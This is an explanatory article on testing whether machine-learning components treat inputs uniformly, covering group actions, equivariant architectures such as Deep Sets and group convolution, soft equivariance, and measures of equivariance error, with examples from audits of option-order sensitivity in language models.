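# Testing whether learned AI components behave uniformly across inputs: invariance, equivariance and size generalization

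## What does it mean for a component to treat its inputs uniformly?

A component is any function produced by machine learning, whether a whole neural network, a single layer, or a part that researchers have located inside the network. People who rely on a component usually expect it to apply one rule to all its inputs. A model that predicts the energy of a molecule should give the same number whichever way the molecule faces. A model that learned to sort lists of ten numbers should ideally also sort lists of a thousand. Ordinary training guarantees neither, because it fits the component to a finite set of examples and does not determine its behaviour on other inputs. Invariance, equivariance and size generalization are the main concepts researchers use to state this expectation precisely enough to prove or test it.

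A multiple-choice question gives a simple example of failure. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited models that pick one of several options for software that acts on the choice without human involvement. One item contrasts a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood and asks which group uses drugs. The text does not give the answer, so the right choice is "Can't answer". With "poor people" as option A and "rich people" as option B, an open model named Laya chose A with probability 0.83. When the researchers swapped the two options, Laya chose A, now "rich people", with probability 0.84.

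Across the twelve models in the audit, such a swap changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model and the category of question. Chance does not explain the high figures, because rerunning most of the models with the questions shuffled into different batches changed only 0.52% of the answers overall, and no more than 4.2% for the noisiest model. Not all models fail. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that two calls to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with different option orders disagreed on 1.6% of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, against 1.7% for two calls with the same order. For the weaker GPT-6 Luna the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, so changing the order increased disagreement in that model.

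The general question, then, is whether a component's output responds as it should, and in no other way, to each of a given family of changes to its input. Answering it takes a little algebra.

### Groups, actions and orbits

A swap of two options can be undone by repeating it, and it can be combined with other swaps. A *group* is a set of transformations with these properties: applying one member after another always has the same effect as applying some single member, the set includes the transformation that changes nothing, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. (The formal definition also requires associativity, which always holds for transformations.) All rotations of space form a group, as do all reorderings of a list, of which there are six for three entries and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

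A rotation affects different kinds of objects differently. It mixes the three coordinates of a velocity but leaves a temperature unchanged. A *group action* is the rule that determines what each transformation g does to a given kind of object x, and the result is written gx. Applying g and then h must give the same result as applying the combined transformation hg. For vectors, the action is often multiplication by an invertible matrix ρ(g), with one such matrix for each transformation.

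A group action on text takes more care to define, because a prompt is only a string of characters. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) let the group act on the structured object behind the prompt, such as the set of answer options, the node labels of a graph or the variable names of a program, and then write the result out in a fixed format. Renaming variables is then an exact group action, just as rotating a molecule is.

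The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Every input lies in exactly one orbit. For Laya's question, the two orderings of the named groups form an orbit of two prompts, and the problem was that the model's choice differed between them.

### Two routes to one result

A component f is *equivariant* under a group G if, for every transformation g in G and every input x,

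f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x).

The left side is the component's output on the transformed input. The right side is its output on the original input, transformed afterwards. The two must be equal. For example, if a model predicts a molecule's dipole moment, an arrow describing how its electric charge is spread, then rotating the molecule and then predicting should give the same arrow as predicting and then rotating the arrow.

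*Invariance* is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves every output unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x). An invariant component is constant on each orbit. A component that predicts a molecule's energy should be invariant under rotation, since the molecule has the same energy in every orientation.

For example, suppose the input is the list (1, 4, 2), the group consists of all reorderings, and g swaps the first two entries. Applying g gives (4, 1, 2).

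- The sum is 7 before the exchange and 7 after it, and the same goes for any reordering of any list. The sum is invariant.
- Squaring each entry gives (1, 16, 4). Exchanging the first two entries of that output gives (16, 1, 4), which is also what comes from squaring (4, 1, 2). Squaring is equivariant.
- The weighted sum 3a + b + c gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 before the exchange and 12 + 1 + 2 = 15 after it. It is not invariant.

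The weighted sum is neither invariant nor equivariant under any action on its outputs. Equivariance would require a fixed rule for what the exchange does to an output of 9. But (2, 1, 2) also has the weighted sum 9, and exchanging its first two entries gives (1, 2, 2), whose weighted sum is 7. The rule would therefore have to send 9 to both 15 and 7, which is impossible.

The function 3a + b + c does pass a weaker test, because exchanging only the last two entries never changes its value. It is therefore invariant under the small group that contains this exchange and "do nothing", and a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it names the group. The same holds for ordinary network parts. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows with one vector that ReLU breaks rotational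 symmetry. Rotating (1, 1) by 180° gives (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the rotation then gives (−1, −1). ReLU is equivariant under reordering, however, because like squaring it treats each entry separately.

A test must also specify how the output should change, because the wrong choice can make a failure look like a success. Laya answered A both before and after the swap, so the letter it returned was invariant. But the letter should have followed the option to its new place (equivariance), so that the text of the chosen option stayed the same (invariance). For this reason, Ok and colleagues count an answer as changed when the content of the chosen option changes, and a model that answers A under every ordering counts as unstable.

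*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network is invariant if its early part is, but that it can also be invariant when none of its parts are. For example, one layer might triple the first entry of a list, and the next might divide the first entry by three and add up all the entries. Neither layer respects reordering, but together they compute the plain sum, which does. Finding a layer that fails the test therefore does not prove that the network fails it.

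### Variation that a group does not capture

Inputs can differ by a transformation, such as a rotation, in size, or in type or context. A group of transformations fully describes only the first kind of difference, because each transformation in a group must be reversible and must turn one valid input into another.

Even some everyday transformations do not fit the definition of a group, which requires every transformation to be reversible. Cropping a photograph and enlarging the remainder permanently discards the edges. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) notes that rotation may also be irreversible in practice, since turning a rectangular image through an arbitrary angle cuts off parts of it. Kvinge and colleagues add changes of background, for which nobody knows a suitable group, and image scaling,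 which they class as a semigroup action, a looser notion that does not require inverses.

Symmetry tests run separately at each length cannot show that a component treats lists of different lengths uniformly, because no reordering turns a list of three entries into a list of four. For example, a component could return the sum for lists of up to three entries and the largest entry for longer ones. It would pass every symmetry test, because its output at each length doesn't depend on the order of the entries, but it would apply different rules to short and long lists.

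Differences of type and context fit the group picture even less well. A part of a language model may mark dates in news articles, and we may want to know whether it also marks them in legal contracts or computer code, but no set of reversible transformations turns one kind of text into another. Where maps between kinds of input do exist, they often lose information. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raise this objection to a theory of architectures based on groups alone, because algorithms commonly transform their data irreversibly. A path-finding routine, for example, condenses many candidate routes into one result. Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, proposes a wider condition for structures such as hierarchies, causal sequences and typed relations. This condition, called naturality, requires a component to commute with every allowed map,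 reversible or not. Group equivariance is the special case with one kind of object and only reversible maps.

### Uniform and accurate are different properties

A function that returns 5 for every input is invariant under every group, but it is useless. Some models behave almost like this in practice. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes for almost every pair, in both orders, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The correct answer switches between yes and no when the sentences swap places, so the task requires equivariance, and the model failed because its answers were nearly invariant.

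Image models can also appear symmetric because they are insensitive to their inputs. Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45° and measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed. The probabilities changed far less for untrained networks with random weights than for trained networks, including some with layers designed to account for rotation. They suspect this is because an untrained network hardly reacts to its input.

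Removing a real dependence on order can also lower accuracy. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had the older model GPT-4.1 mini write a free-text answer before seeing any options, then used a fixed text-matching program to choose the closest option. Option order cannot influence this procedure, and none of its answers changed under reordering, but it got only 46.67% of the MMLU questions right. When asked directly, the model got 81.84% right, but 20.26% of its answers depended on the order. Ok and colleagues tested a milder repair that combines each option's probability under one ordering with its probability under the reverse. Answers changed less often and accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order also rose, by 6.2 points.

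Uniformity alone does not guarantee accuracy, but high accuracy over all versions of the inputs limits non-uniformity, as Ok and colleagues show by counting. Suppose a model answers each question once for every rotation of its K options. If the option it chooses changes, at least one of the K answers must be wrong. With an overall accuracy of A, the share of questions whose answer changes can therefore be at most K(1 − A). A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 20% of them, and a model that is always right cannot change its answer on any.

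### Proof, training and measurement

The best reason to believe that a component is uniform is a proof from its architecture. If a network passes every entry of a list through the same learned function and adds up the results, its output cannot depend on the order of the entries. This holds for every setting of the weights and, as Lippmann and Hamprecht stress, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. But the guarantee covers only the invariance built into the design. Von, one of the models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues audited, processes answer options in an order-invariant way and changed 0.0% of its choices when the options moved. Swapping the two sentences inside the text of the yes-or-no question still shifted its probability of naming the stereotypical one by 0.152.

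Most networks come with no such proof. An *unconstrained model* is one whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry, although training may bring its weights close to satisfying it. Developers usually encourage this through *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, with the target outputs transformed to match. For example, a model that learns to predict forces on atoms would be trained on each molecule in many orientations, with the forces rotated accordingly. This penalizes uneven behaviour only on the copies sampled in training, so the model may still behave unevenly on other inputs. Kvinge and colleagues found that rotation invariance learned in this way carried over only mildly to unfamiliar images. Augmentation is therefore a reason to expect some uniformity, but only weak evidence of a high degree of it.

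Measurement works for any component that the tester can run, including a commercial model behind an interface. The tester compares the two routes on chosen inputs and transformations, and the result supports a claim only about those and whatever they fairly represent. For example, 3a + b + c would get a perfect score on a million lists if the tester only exchanged the last two entries, even though exchanging the first two can change the result. For language models, repeating one prompt many times cannot, in general, show whether the model treats transformed versions of that prompt uniformly. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that two models can respond identically to the original prompt, over any number of repetitions, and still reach different decisions once the tester averages their responses over the whole orbit.

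## How can equivariance be built into a network?

A neural network is a chain of layers, and equivariance carries over from the layers to the chain. Suppose a first layer f satisfies f(gx) = ρ₁(g)f(x), and a second layer h is equivariant when its inputs transform by ρ₁ and its outputs by ρ₂. Then

h(f(gx)) = h(ρ₁(g)f(x)) = ρ₂(g)h(f(x)),

so the two layers together are equivariant, and the same step adds a third layer or a hundredth. If the last layer is invariant, so is the whole network. A designer can therefore work on one layer at a time, as long as the output of each layer transforms in the way that the next layer's design assumes. The result is *built-in equivariance*, which the architecture guarantees for every setting of the weights.

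### A layer that respects reordering

An ordinary linear layer multiplies a list x of n numbers by an n × n matrix W in which every entry is a free weight. A reordering of the list is also a matrix, P, with a single 1 in each row and column. Equivariance requires WPx = PWx for every x, so W must commute with every P. Equivalently, reordering the rows and columns of W in the same way must leave W unchanged. This has two consequences:

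- Exchanging positions i and j moves the diagonal entry Wᵢᵢ to the place of Wⱼⱼ. The two must be equal, so all diagonal entries are the same.
- For any two pairs of distinct positions, (i, j) and (k, l), some reordering sends i to k and j to l. It moves Wᵢⱼ to the place of Wₖₗ, so all off-diagonal entries are the same.

The matrix must therefore have the form

W = aI + b11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. Conversely, every matrix of this form works, because I and 11ᵀ both commute with every reordering. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved this result and built networks by stacking such layers. Two weights replace n², or a million for a list of a thousand entries. Each output is a times its own input plus b times the sum of all inputs.

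With a = 2 and b = 1, the layer maps the list (1, 4, 2), whose sum is 7, to (2 + 7, 8 + 7, 4 + 7) = (9, 15, 11). Swapping the first two inputs to get (4, 1, 2) also swaps the first two outputs, giving (15, 9, 11). Applying ReLU to each entry afterwards preserves the equivariance. When each list entry is itself a vector of features, a and b become matrices.

The invariant design from the previous section adds up the values of one learned function φ over all entries. If a second learned function then processes the sum, the design can represent many invariant functions. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function of sets has this form if the elements come from a countable collection. For real numbers, they proved it for continuous functions on sets of a fixed size. For example, the product of two numbers is a function of the sum of φ(x) = (x, x²) over both numbers. For 1 and 4,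 the two sums are 5 and 17, and (5² − 17)/2 = 4.

A second way to derive the layer, which also works for more complicated groups, uses *irreducible representations*, the basic ways a group can act on a vector space that do not divide into smaller ones. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, splits a list into its average, repeated n times, and the deviations from that average. Reordering never turns one part into the other, and neither part splits further. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map cannot mix parts of different types. In the cases Sverdlov treats, it can only multiply each part by a number. For aI + b11ᵀ, these numbers are a + nb for the average and a for the deviations. In the example above, they are 5 and 2. The average goes from 7/3 to 35/3, and the deviation of the first entry goes from −4/3 to −8/3. They add up to 9, as before.

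The same method counts the free weights of other layers, since each type of irreducible part that occurs m times contributes m² weights. A graph with n nodes is often stored as an n × n table of the relations between nodes, and renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and columns together. For n of at least 4, Sverdlov finds seven irreducible parts of four types, which occur two, three, one and one times. The layer therefore has 4 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 15 free weights. Earlier researchers had found the same number by listing the patterns of weight sharing. If the rows and columns can be reordered independently, only four weights remain, because a larger symmetry group allows fewer free weights.

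### Convolution over shifts and over other groups

The same reasoning, applied to shifts instead of reorderings, gives convolution, the standard layer for images. If W commutes with every shift, the weight from input position j to output position i can depend only on the difference i − j. For a list whose end joins its beginning, this reduces n² weights to n. Most designers also set the weights between distant positions to zero, which leaves a small filter that slides over the input. Many networks discard some positions between layers, which can break the symmetry through *aliasing*, the distortion that appears when a signal contains detail too fine for its sampling grid. The edges of real images can also break the symmetry.

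An ordinary convolutional network shares weights across shifts but not rotations, so it has to learn each orientation separately. For example, a filter that responds to vertical edges may not respond to horizontal ones. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced *group convolution*, which extends weight sharing to other transformations. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain the construction, which is easiest to follow for the four rotations of an image by multiples of 90°.

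The first layer applies four rotated copies of one filter and so produces four feature maps, one per orientation. Turning the image by 90° turns each map and also moves its contents to the next orientation. Later layers must respect this pattern. Leaving out the position within the image, such a layer computes

output(g) = Σₕ F(h) κ(g⁻¹h),

where F(h) is the feature for orientation h and κ holds the learned weights. The weight between two orientations depends only on the rotation from one to the other, just as the weight in ordinary convolution depends only on i − j. A rotation of the input moves values to new places without mixing them, so ReLU is safe here. Averaging over the four orientations at the end removes the dependence on orientation.

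The network stores features for each transformation, so it needs more memory and computation as the number of transformations grows. Precision is also limited in three dimensions because, apart from groups built around a single axis, the only finite groups of rotations are those of the Platonic solids, and the largest has 60 members. Exact equivariance under all rotations in space requires another method.

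### Layers for rotation in three dimensions

Irreducible representations provide one way to build equivariance into a network. Rotations in three-dimensional space have exactly one irreducible representation for each degree l = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the representation of degree l acts on 2l + 1 numbers. Degree 0 is a single number that does not change under rotation, such as a temperature. Degree 1 is a vector with three components. Degree 2 has five components and occurs in, for example, the stress inside a material. A general 3 × 3 tensor splits into one part of each of these degrees, and its nine components divide into 1 + 3 + 5.

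In what Lippmann and Hamprecht call tensor field networks, every hidden feature has a degree that determines how it transforms, and this restricts each building block. A linear layer may combine features of the same degree, for example by adding half of one arrow to twice another, but it must give all components of a feature, such as an arrow's horizontal and vertical components, the same weight. The network also cannot apply ReLU to arrows, because that would break rotational symmetry. A common replacement multiplies the whole arrow by a number computed from a degree-0 feature, which changes the arrow's length and at most reverses its direction.

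With these layers alone, an arrow could never influence a temperature. Information passes between degrees through the *tensor product*, which multiplies every component of one feature by every component of another and combines the results into irreducible parts. For two arrows, the nine products combine into the dot product (degree 0), the cross product (degree 1) and a five-component remainder (degree 2). In general, features of degrees l₁ and l₂ yield one part for each degree from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. To pass information from one atom to its neighbour, a network for molecules takes the tensor product of the first atom's features and a description of the direction between the two atoms. It scales the result by a learned function of their distance, which can take any form because rotation does not change distances.

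Tensor products require a lot of computation. If the network uses all degrees up to L, there are about L³ combinations of two input degrees and an output degree, and each takes up to about L³ multiplications. The total grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies the work by 64. Passaro and Zitnick found an equivalent computation, based on rotations about a single axis, that reduces the growth to L³, or a factor of 8 per doubling.

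### Wrapping an arbitrary network

Other methods leave the network alone and add a procedure around it. The simplest runs the network f on every transformed version of the input, undoes the transformation on each output, and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = average over all g of ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx).

This *group-averaged prediction*, also called the twirled prediction, is equivariant for any f. At the input hx, the average is over the terms ρ(g)⁻¹f(ghx). Setting k = gh turns each term into ρ(h)ρ(k)⁻¹f(kx), and k runs through the whole group as g does. The factor ρ(h) comes out of the average, so f̄(hx) = ρ(h)f̄(x).

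For instance, averaging the weighted sum 3a + b + c over all six orders of its inputs gives 5/3 of the plain sum, which is 35/3 for every ordering of (1, 4, 2). But a list of twenty entries has far too many orderings to average over. For a continuous group such as rotations, one generally has to average over a sample instead, and then the equivariance is only approximate.

*Frame averaging* reduces the number of runs by averaging over a small set of transformations that depends on the input. The guarantee still holds if the set changes consistently with the input, so that every version of an input leads to the same collection of transformed inputs. For a cloud of atoms, the set can come from the directions in which the atoms are most and least spread out, plus the direction perpendicular to both. If the spreads along these three axes differ, the cloud determines the axes but not which end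 of each is positive. That leaves eight choices of sign, four of which correspond to rotations without a reflection, so the network needs only four runs instead of infinitely many.

*Canonicalization* uses only one transformation. It brings each input to a standard pose, runs the network once, and transforms the output back if the task requires it. For lists of numbers, sorting does this. Every ordering of (1, 4, 2) becomes (1, 2, 4), so 3a + b + c always gives 9. For molecules, a fixed rule or a small equivariant network can choose the pose. Some methods choose a separate pose around each atom, so a chemical group gives the network the same input whichever way it points. But the same arrow then has different coordinates at different atoms, and Lippmann and Hamprecht note that many such methods do not convert between these coordinates when passing information between atoms.

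The drawback of canonicalization is that a small change in the input can make the standard pose jump. Suppose the rule for points in a plane is to turn the input until the point farthest from the centre lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the two farthest points lie in perpendicular directions at distances 1.000 and 1.001, moving the first one outwards by 0.002 makes it the farthest, and the standard pose turns by 90°. The network that processes the turned input has no built-in symmetry, so its output may jump too. This matters in molecular simulation, where programs often compute forces from the slope of the predicted energy, because the slope is undefined at a jump.

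Lippmann and Hamprecht cite impossibility results showing that no continuous canonicalization exists in full generality, so a cleverer rule cannot always remove the problem. In their example, a tiny dent determines the pose of a nearly perfect sphere. Smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere hardly changes the shape but can turn the pose by any angle. Averaging over several frames can help if the method gives little weight to frames close to a discontinuity.

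Canonicalization may not be exactly invariant on images. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a remaining error in a canonicalized image classifier. They attribute it to rotation cutting off the image's corners, since the missing pixels can change the predicted pose.

### Enforcing a symmetry softly

Exact equivariance is sometimes too strict for a task. A walking person looks much the same from the north and from the east, but not upside down, because gravity acts vertically. Soft methods encourage a network to respect a symmetry but let it deviate where the data don't fit.

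One option is to add a penalty to the training loss. Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, train an unconstrained model to minimize

α × (error on the original examples) + β × (error on transformed examples).

Each training step draws new random transformations, and the second term compares the model's predictions with the transformed correct answers, so it penalizes inaccuracy as well as asymmetry. Data augmentation is the special case α = 0, β = 1. In Elhag and colleagues' experiments, a larger β made the models more equivariant. For particles moving under Newton's laws, which have full rotational symmetry, it also made them more accurate. For recordings of people walking and running, an intermediate β worked best. Like data augmentation, however, the penalty provides no guarantee for inputs not seen in training.

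Other methods relax the equivariance constraint in the layers themselves. Finzi and colleagues' *residual pathway priors* add an unconstrained branch alongside each equivariant layer, which roughly doubles the size of the model. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (Veefkind and Cesa, 2024) builds on the fact that averaging any linear layer over the group makes it equivariant. For reorderings, this means averaging P⁻¹WP over all permutation matrices P. Every diagonal entry of W becomes the mean diagonal entry and every off-diagonal entry becomes the mean off-diagonal entry, giving a matrix of the form aI + b11ᵀ. The method replaces the equal weights in this average with a learned distribution over the group. Training starts from equal weights, so the layer is equivariant at first and becomes less equivariant only if that reduces the loss.

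The learned distribution also shows which transformations a layer still treats alike. Veefkind and Cesa give the example of a lung scan, where small patches of tissue look similar in any orientation but the left and right lungs are roughly mirror images. A network that must tell the lungs apart has to give up reflection symmetry for large features. Since later layers cannot properly restore a symmetry that an earlier one has broken, the training loss also discourages each layer's distribution from differing from the previous layer's.

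Rahman and colleagues let the user choose how strictly to enforce a symmetry, and they bound the error for each choice. In the simplest case, a layer has one output, w · x, that should be invariant under rotation. Rotating x by a small angle t changes it by about tAx, where A is a fixed matrix called the generator, so the output changes by about t(Aᵀw) · x. The output is therefore nearly invariant if Aᵀw is small. A standard decomposition of A gives a set of directions for w, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a rotation affects it. The method keeps only the parts of w along directions whose singular values are below a cut-off b. The user can set b anywhere from small values, which enforce the symmetry strictly, to large values, which leave the weights free. The method adds no parameters and works on networks that have already been trained.

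For rotations in the plane, Rahman and colleagues prove that the change in output, relative to the size of the weights and the input, is at most πb plus a remainder from the approximation for small angles. How much this guarantees depends on the range of angles. For example, when the input is a set of readings taken all around a circle, a weight pattern that goes through k full cycles has singular value k. With b = 1 only the constant pattern remains, so the layer averages the readings and is exactly invariant, which makes the bound unnecessary. Raising b slightly above 1 admits patterns with one cycle, but the bound for arbitrary rotations then exceeds π. This is uninformative, because rotation preserves the length of the input and the relative change can therefore never be more than 2. For rotations of up to 30°, the same reasoning gives about 0.52b, which does restrict the change when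 b is just above 1.

These bounds cover a single linear layer, and errors can grow from layer to layer, so the whole network still needs testing. Rahman and colleagues rotated test images by up to 30° and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For ViT, a widely used image model, their method reduced this change from 0.0036 to 0.0015 on ImageNet, a large image collection, with slightly higher accuracy. On the smaller CIFAR-10, the change fell only from 0.0721 to 0.0702.

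### Equivariant networks cannot break ties

Exact equivariance has a cost that no choice of weights can avoid. Suppose a transformation h leaves an input unchanged, so that hx = x. Then

f(x) = f(hx) = ρ(h)f(x),

which means that h leaves the output unchanged too. The output is always at least as symmetric as the input. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, credit this theorem to Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) and call it Curie's principle.

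Swapping the first two entries of the list (2, 2, 5) leaves it unchanged, so every reordering-equivariant network must give those entries equal outputs. For example, the layer with a = 2 and b = 1 returns (13, 13, 19), and no later equivariant layer can separate the two 13s. Such a network therefore cannot choose one of two equivalent items. If a job must run on exactly one of two identical machines, the network has to score both machines equally, even though either would be fine.

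Outputs can also become more symmetric than the theorem requires. For example, a network might use a single arrow to describe an equilateral triangle with a point at its centre. The arrows from the centre to the three corners add up to zero, and any other arrow that the network computes equivariantly from the triangle must also be zero, so the description cannot show which way the triangle faces. Lin and colleagues work out which degrees of feature have this problem for each kind of symmetry. For the triangle, features of degree 2 record its plane but not its rotation within that plane, and degree 3 is the lowest that records both.

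They tested the theory on figures with two-, three-, four- and sixfold symmetry, using two kinds of network with one to four layers. For each degree of feature, they compared a network's descriptions of a figure and a rotated copy. The largest difference was either above 10⁻³ or below 10⁻⁶ (rounding error), and the theory correctly predicted which. Adding layers or features of the same degree did not help. Designers can avoid this loss by including features of a suitable degree.

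Suitable features do not break ties, however, because the two 2s in the list are interchangeable. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh address this by relaxing the equivariance requirement. Another remedy is to attach a random number to each entry, so that the input is no longer symmetric. The network can then choose between the two 2s, but its choice depends on the random numbers, and only the probabilities of the possible choices respect the symmetry.

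## How is the error of an approximately equivariant model measured?

Many trained models are approximately but not exactly equivariant. An *equivariance error* measures how far a component departs from equivariance, and an error of zero means the component is exactly equivariant. Researchers use several such measures, and the choice matters because two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

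### Comparing two outputs

The simplest measure, the *pairwise error*, is the distance between f(gx) and ρ(g)f(x) for a chosen input x and transformation g. By definition, the two are equal if the model f is exactly equivariant. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) uses this measure to test image networks designed for rotations by multiples of 90°.

The pairwise error scales with the outputs, so doubling every output doubles the error. An error of 0.2 is tiny for a quantity that is usually around 1,000, but large for a probability. Testers can divide the error by a typical output size, but they have to choose that size, as well as the distance used to compare outputs.

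Kvinge and colleagues show how much these choices matter. Their *empirical equivariance deviation* is the average distance between f(gx) and a transformed reference output, over a sample of inputs and all transformations in a finite group. If the output should be invariant, the reference is the mean output over the orbit of x. If every transformation except the identity should change the output, the reference is f(x), and the measure is the average pairwise error.

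They used it to compare a conventional image network, trained on rotated digits, with a network built from rotation-equivariant layers. They compared the lists of features that each network passes to its final classifier, and divided each measure by its typical value between different images. The equivariant network was more invariant by ordinary distance, but the conventional network was more invariant by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists. Without the division, the equivariant network was more invariant by cosine similarity too. This may be because the equivariant network kept versions of one image closer together, while the conventional network pushed different images further apart.

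The result also depends on which transformations the tester samples. For images, testing with whole-pixel shifts can miss errors that appear under half-pixel shifts.

Some of the measured error may come from the test itself. Rotating an image by 30° leaves gaps at the corners and means computing new pixel values from the old ones. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the corner artefacts alone lowered accuracy, so they blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, during both training and testing. Kvinge and colleagues saw measured equivariance decline from block to block even in the rotation-equivariant design, and suspect that such artefacts build up. Where the data allow it, testers can avoid the problem by using only transformations that map the pixel grid exactly onto itself, such as quarter turns of a square image.

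### The spread of back-transformed predictions

The pairwise error treats f(x) as the reference, but x is only one version of the input and the model may be unusually wrong on it. A more even-handed measure uses the back-transformed predictions ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) for the whole orbit. An equivariant model gives the same result for every g. For any other model the results scatter around their mean, the group-averaged prediction f̄(x) from the previous section, and the equivariance error is their variance:

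V(x) = average over g of ‖ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) − f̄(x)‖².

Two recent papers use versions of this quantity. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) averages V(x) over the inputs and divides by the number of output components. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) takes the square root of V(x) for each input. Its formula compares f(gx) with f̄(gx) without transforming the outputs back. This gives the same distance, because f̄ is equivariant, so f̄(gx) = ρ(g)f̄(x), and undoing a rotation does not change the distance between two outputs. The two papers' formulas therefore differ only in the root and the normalization.

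Domina and colleagues prove several useful properties. For a continuous function, V(x) is zero only if the function is equivariant along the whole orbit of x. It does not depend on which version of the input the tester starts from. Adding an exactly equivariant function to the model leaves it unchanged, so it measures only the asymmetric part. It also has a form that is easier to compute:

V(x) = average over g of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖f̄(x)‖².

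The variance is closely related to the pairwise error. If the tester draws two transformations at random, the squared distance between the two back-transformed predictions is 2V(x) on average. A single pair gives a noisy estimate, however, and Shen and colleagues criticize earlier measures for effectively using only two samples per input.

The measure requires a group over which a uniform average exists. Rotations have such an average, but the Lorentz group of special relativity does not, because it includes changes of velocity and there is no largest one. For groups like this, the tester has to restrict the range of transformations, and the result depends on the range chosen.

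### How much of the loss comes from asymmetry

Shen and colleagues show that the variance is one of two parts of the model's squared error, which makes it easier to interpret than it would be on its own.

Let y be the correct output for x, and suppose that the correct output for gx is ρ(g)y. Write z = ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) for the back-transformed prediction. If the transformations preserve distances, the squared error on gx equals ‖z − y‖². Now split z − y into (z − f̄(x)) + (f̄(x) − y) and expand the square:

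‖z − y‖² = ‖z − f̄(x)‖² + 2(z − f̄(x))·(f̄(x) − y) + ‖f̄(x) − y‖².

Averaged over g, the middle term is zero, because f̄(x) is the mean of z and deviations from a mean average to zero. This leaves

average loss = ‖f̄(x) − y‖² + V(x),

or the loss of the group-averaged prediction plus the equivariance error. Dividing both sides by the number of output components turns this into the usual mean squared error.

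For example, take the group {+1, −1}, where −1 changes the sign of both input and output. An equivariant function must satisfy f(−x) = −f(x). The function f(x) = x + 0.2x² does not, because of the squared term. Suppose x = 1 and the target is 1.5.

- The model predicts f(1) = 1.2 for the original input.
- For the transformed input it predicts f(−1) = −0.8, which becomes 0.8 when transformed back.
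- The group-averaged prediction is 1.0, and each prediction is 0.2 away from it, so V = 0.04.
- The two losses are (1.2 − 1.5)² = 0.09 and (0.8 − 1.5)² = 0.49, which average to 0.29.
- The group-averaged prediction has a loss of (1.0 − 1.5)² = 0.25, and 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

About 14% of the loss therefore comes from asymmetry and would disappear if the user replaced the model with its group average. We cannot infer from this how well a model with built-in equivariance would do, because training one could lead to quite different predictions.

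The split applies to the loss over all versions of the input. On x = 1 alone, the original model has a loss of 0.09, while the group average has a loss of 0.25. Averaging can therefore make a model worse on data that nearly always come in one orientation, even though it never increases the squared error over the whole orbit.

Taking square roots also changes the percentage. In the example, the square root of V is 0.2 and that of the total loss is about 0.54, a ratio of 37%, while the ratio without square roots is the 14% given earlier. An equivariance error reported as "10% of the model error" in one paper may therefore be the same degree of asymmetry as "1% of the loss" in another.

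Shen and colleagues extend the idea to other convex losses, for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. They define the equivariance error as the total loss minus the loss of the group-averaged prediction. They state that this difference is zero only for an exactly equivariant model, which is true for squared error but not for every convex loss. With absolute error, the two predictions in the example have losses of 0.3 and 0.7, which average to 0.5. The group-averaged prediction also has a loss of 0.5, so the difference is zero even though the model is not equivariant.

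The equivariance error's share of the loss also depends on the size of the other errors in the loss. In one of Shen and colleagues' force-prediction models, the share fell to 0.1% early in training and then rose to 0.3% for a time. It rose even though the model had not become less symmetric, because the rest of the loss kept falling while the equivariance error levelled off.

Dividing by something other than the loss can change the diagnosis. The model Proteína turns random noise into protein structures in stages numbered from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished structure). Earlier researchers measured the variance of its normalized predictions and found the largest asymmetry at stage 0.5. Shen and colleagues used the share of the loss and found it at stage 0.9. They argue that the earlier measure mixes asymmetry with the difficulty of the task, which gets easier towards the end. The share of the loss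 is useful for finding where asymmetry reduces accuracy the most, and V itself for measuring the absolute size of the asymmetry.

### Correcting for a small sample

For a continuous group, the tester can try only a limited number N of transformations, and so uses the sample mean in place of the true group average. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the measured variance is too low on average. The standard correction is to multiply it by N/(N − 1).

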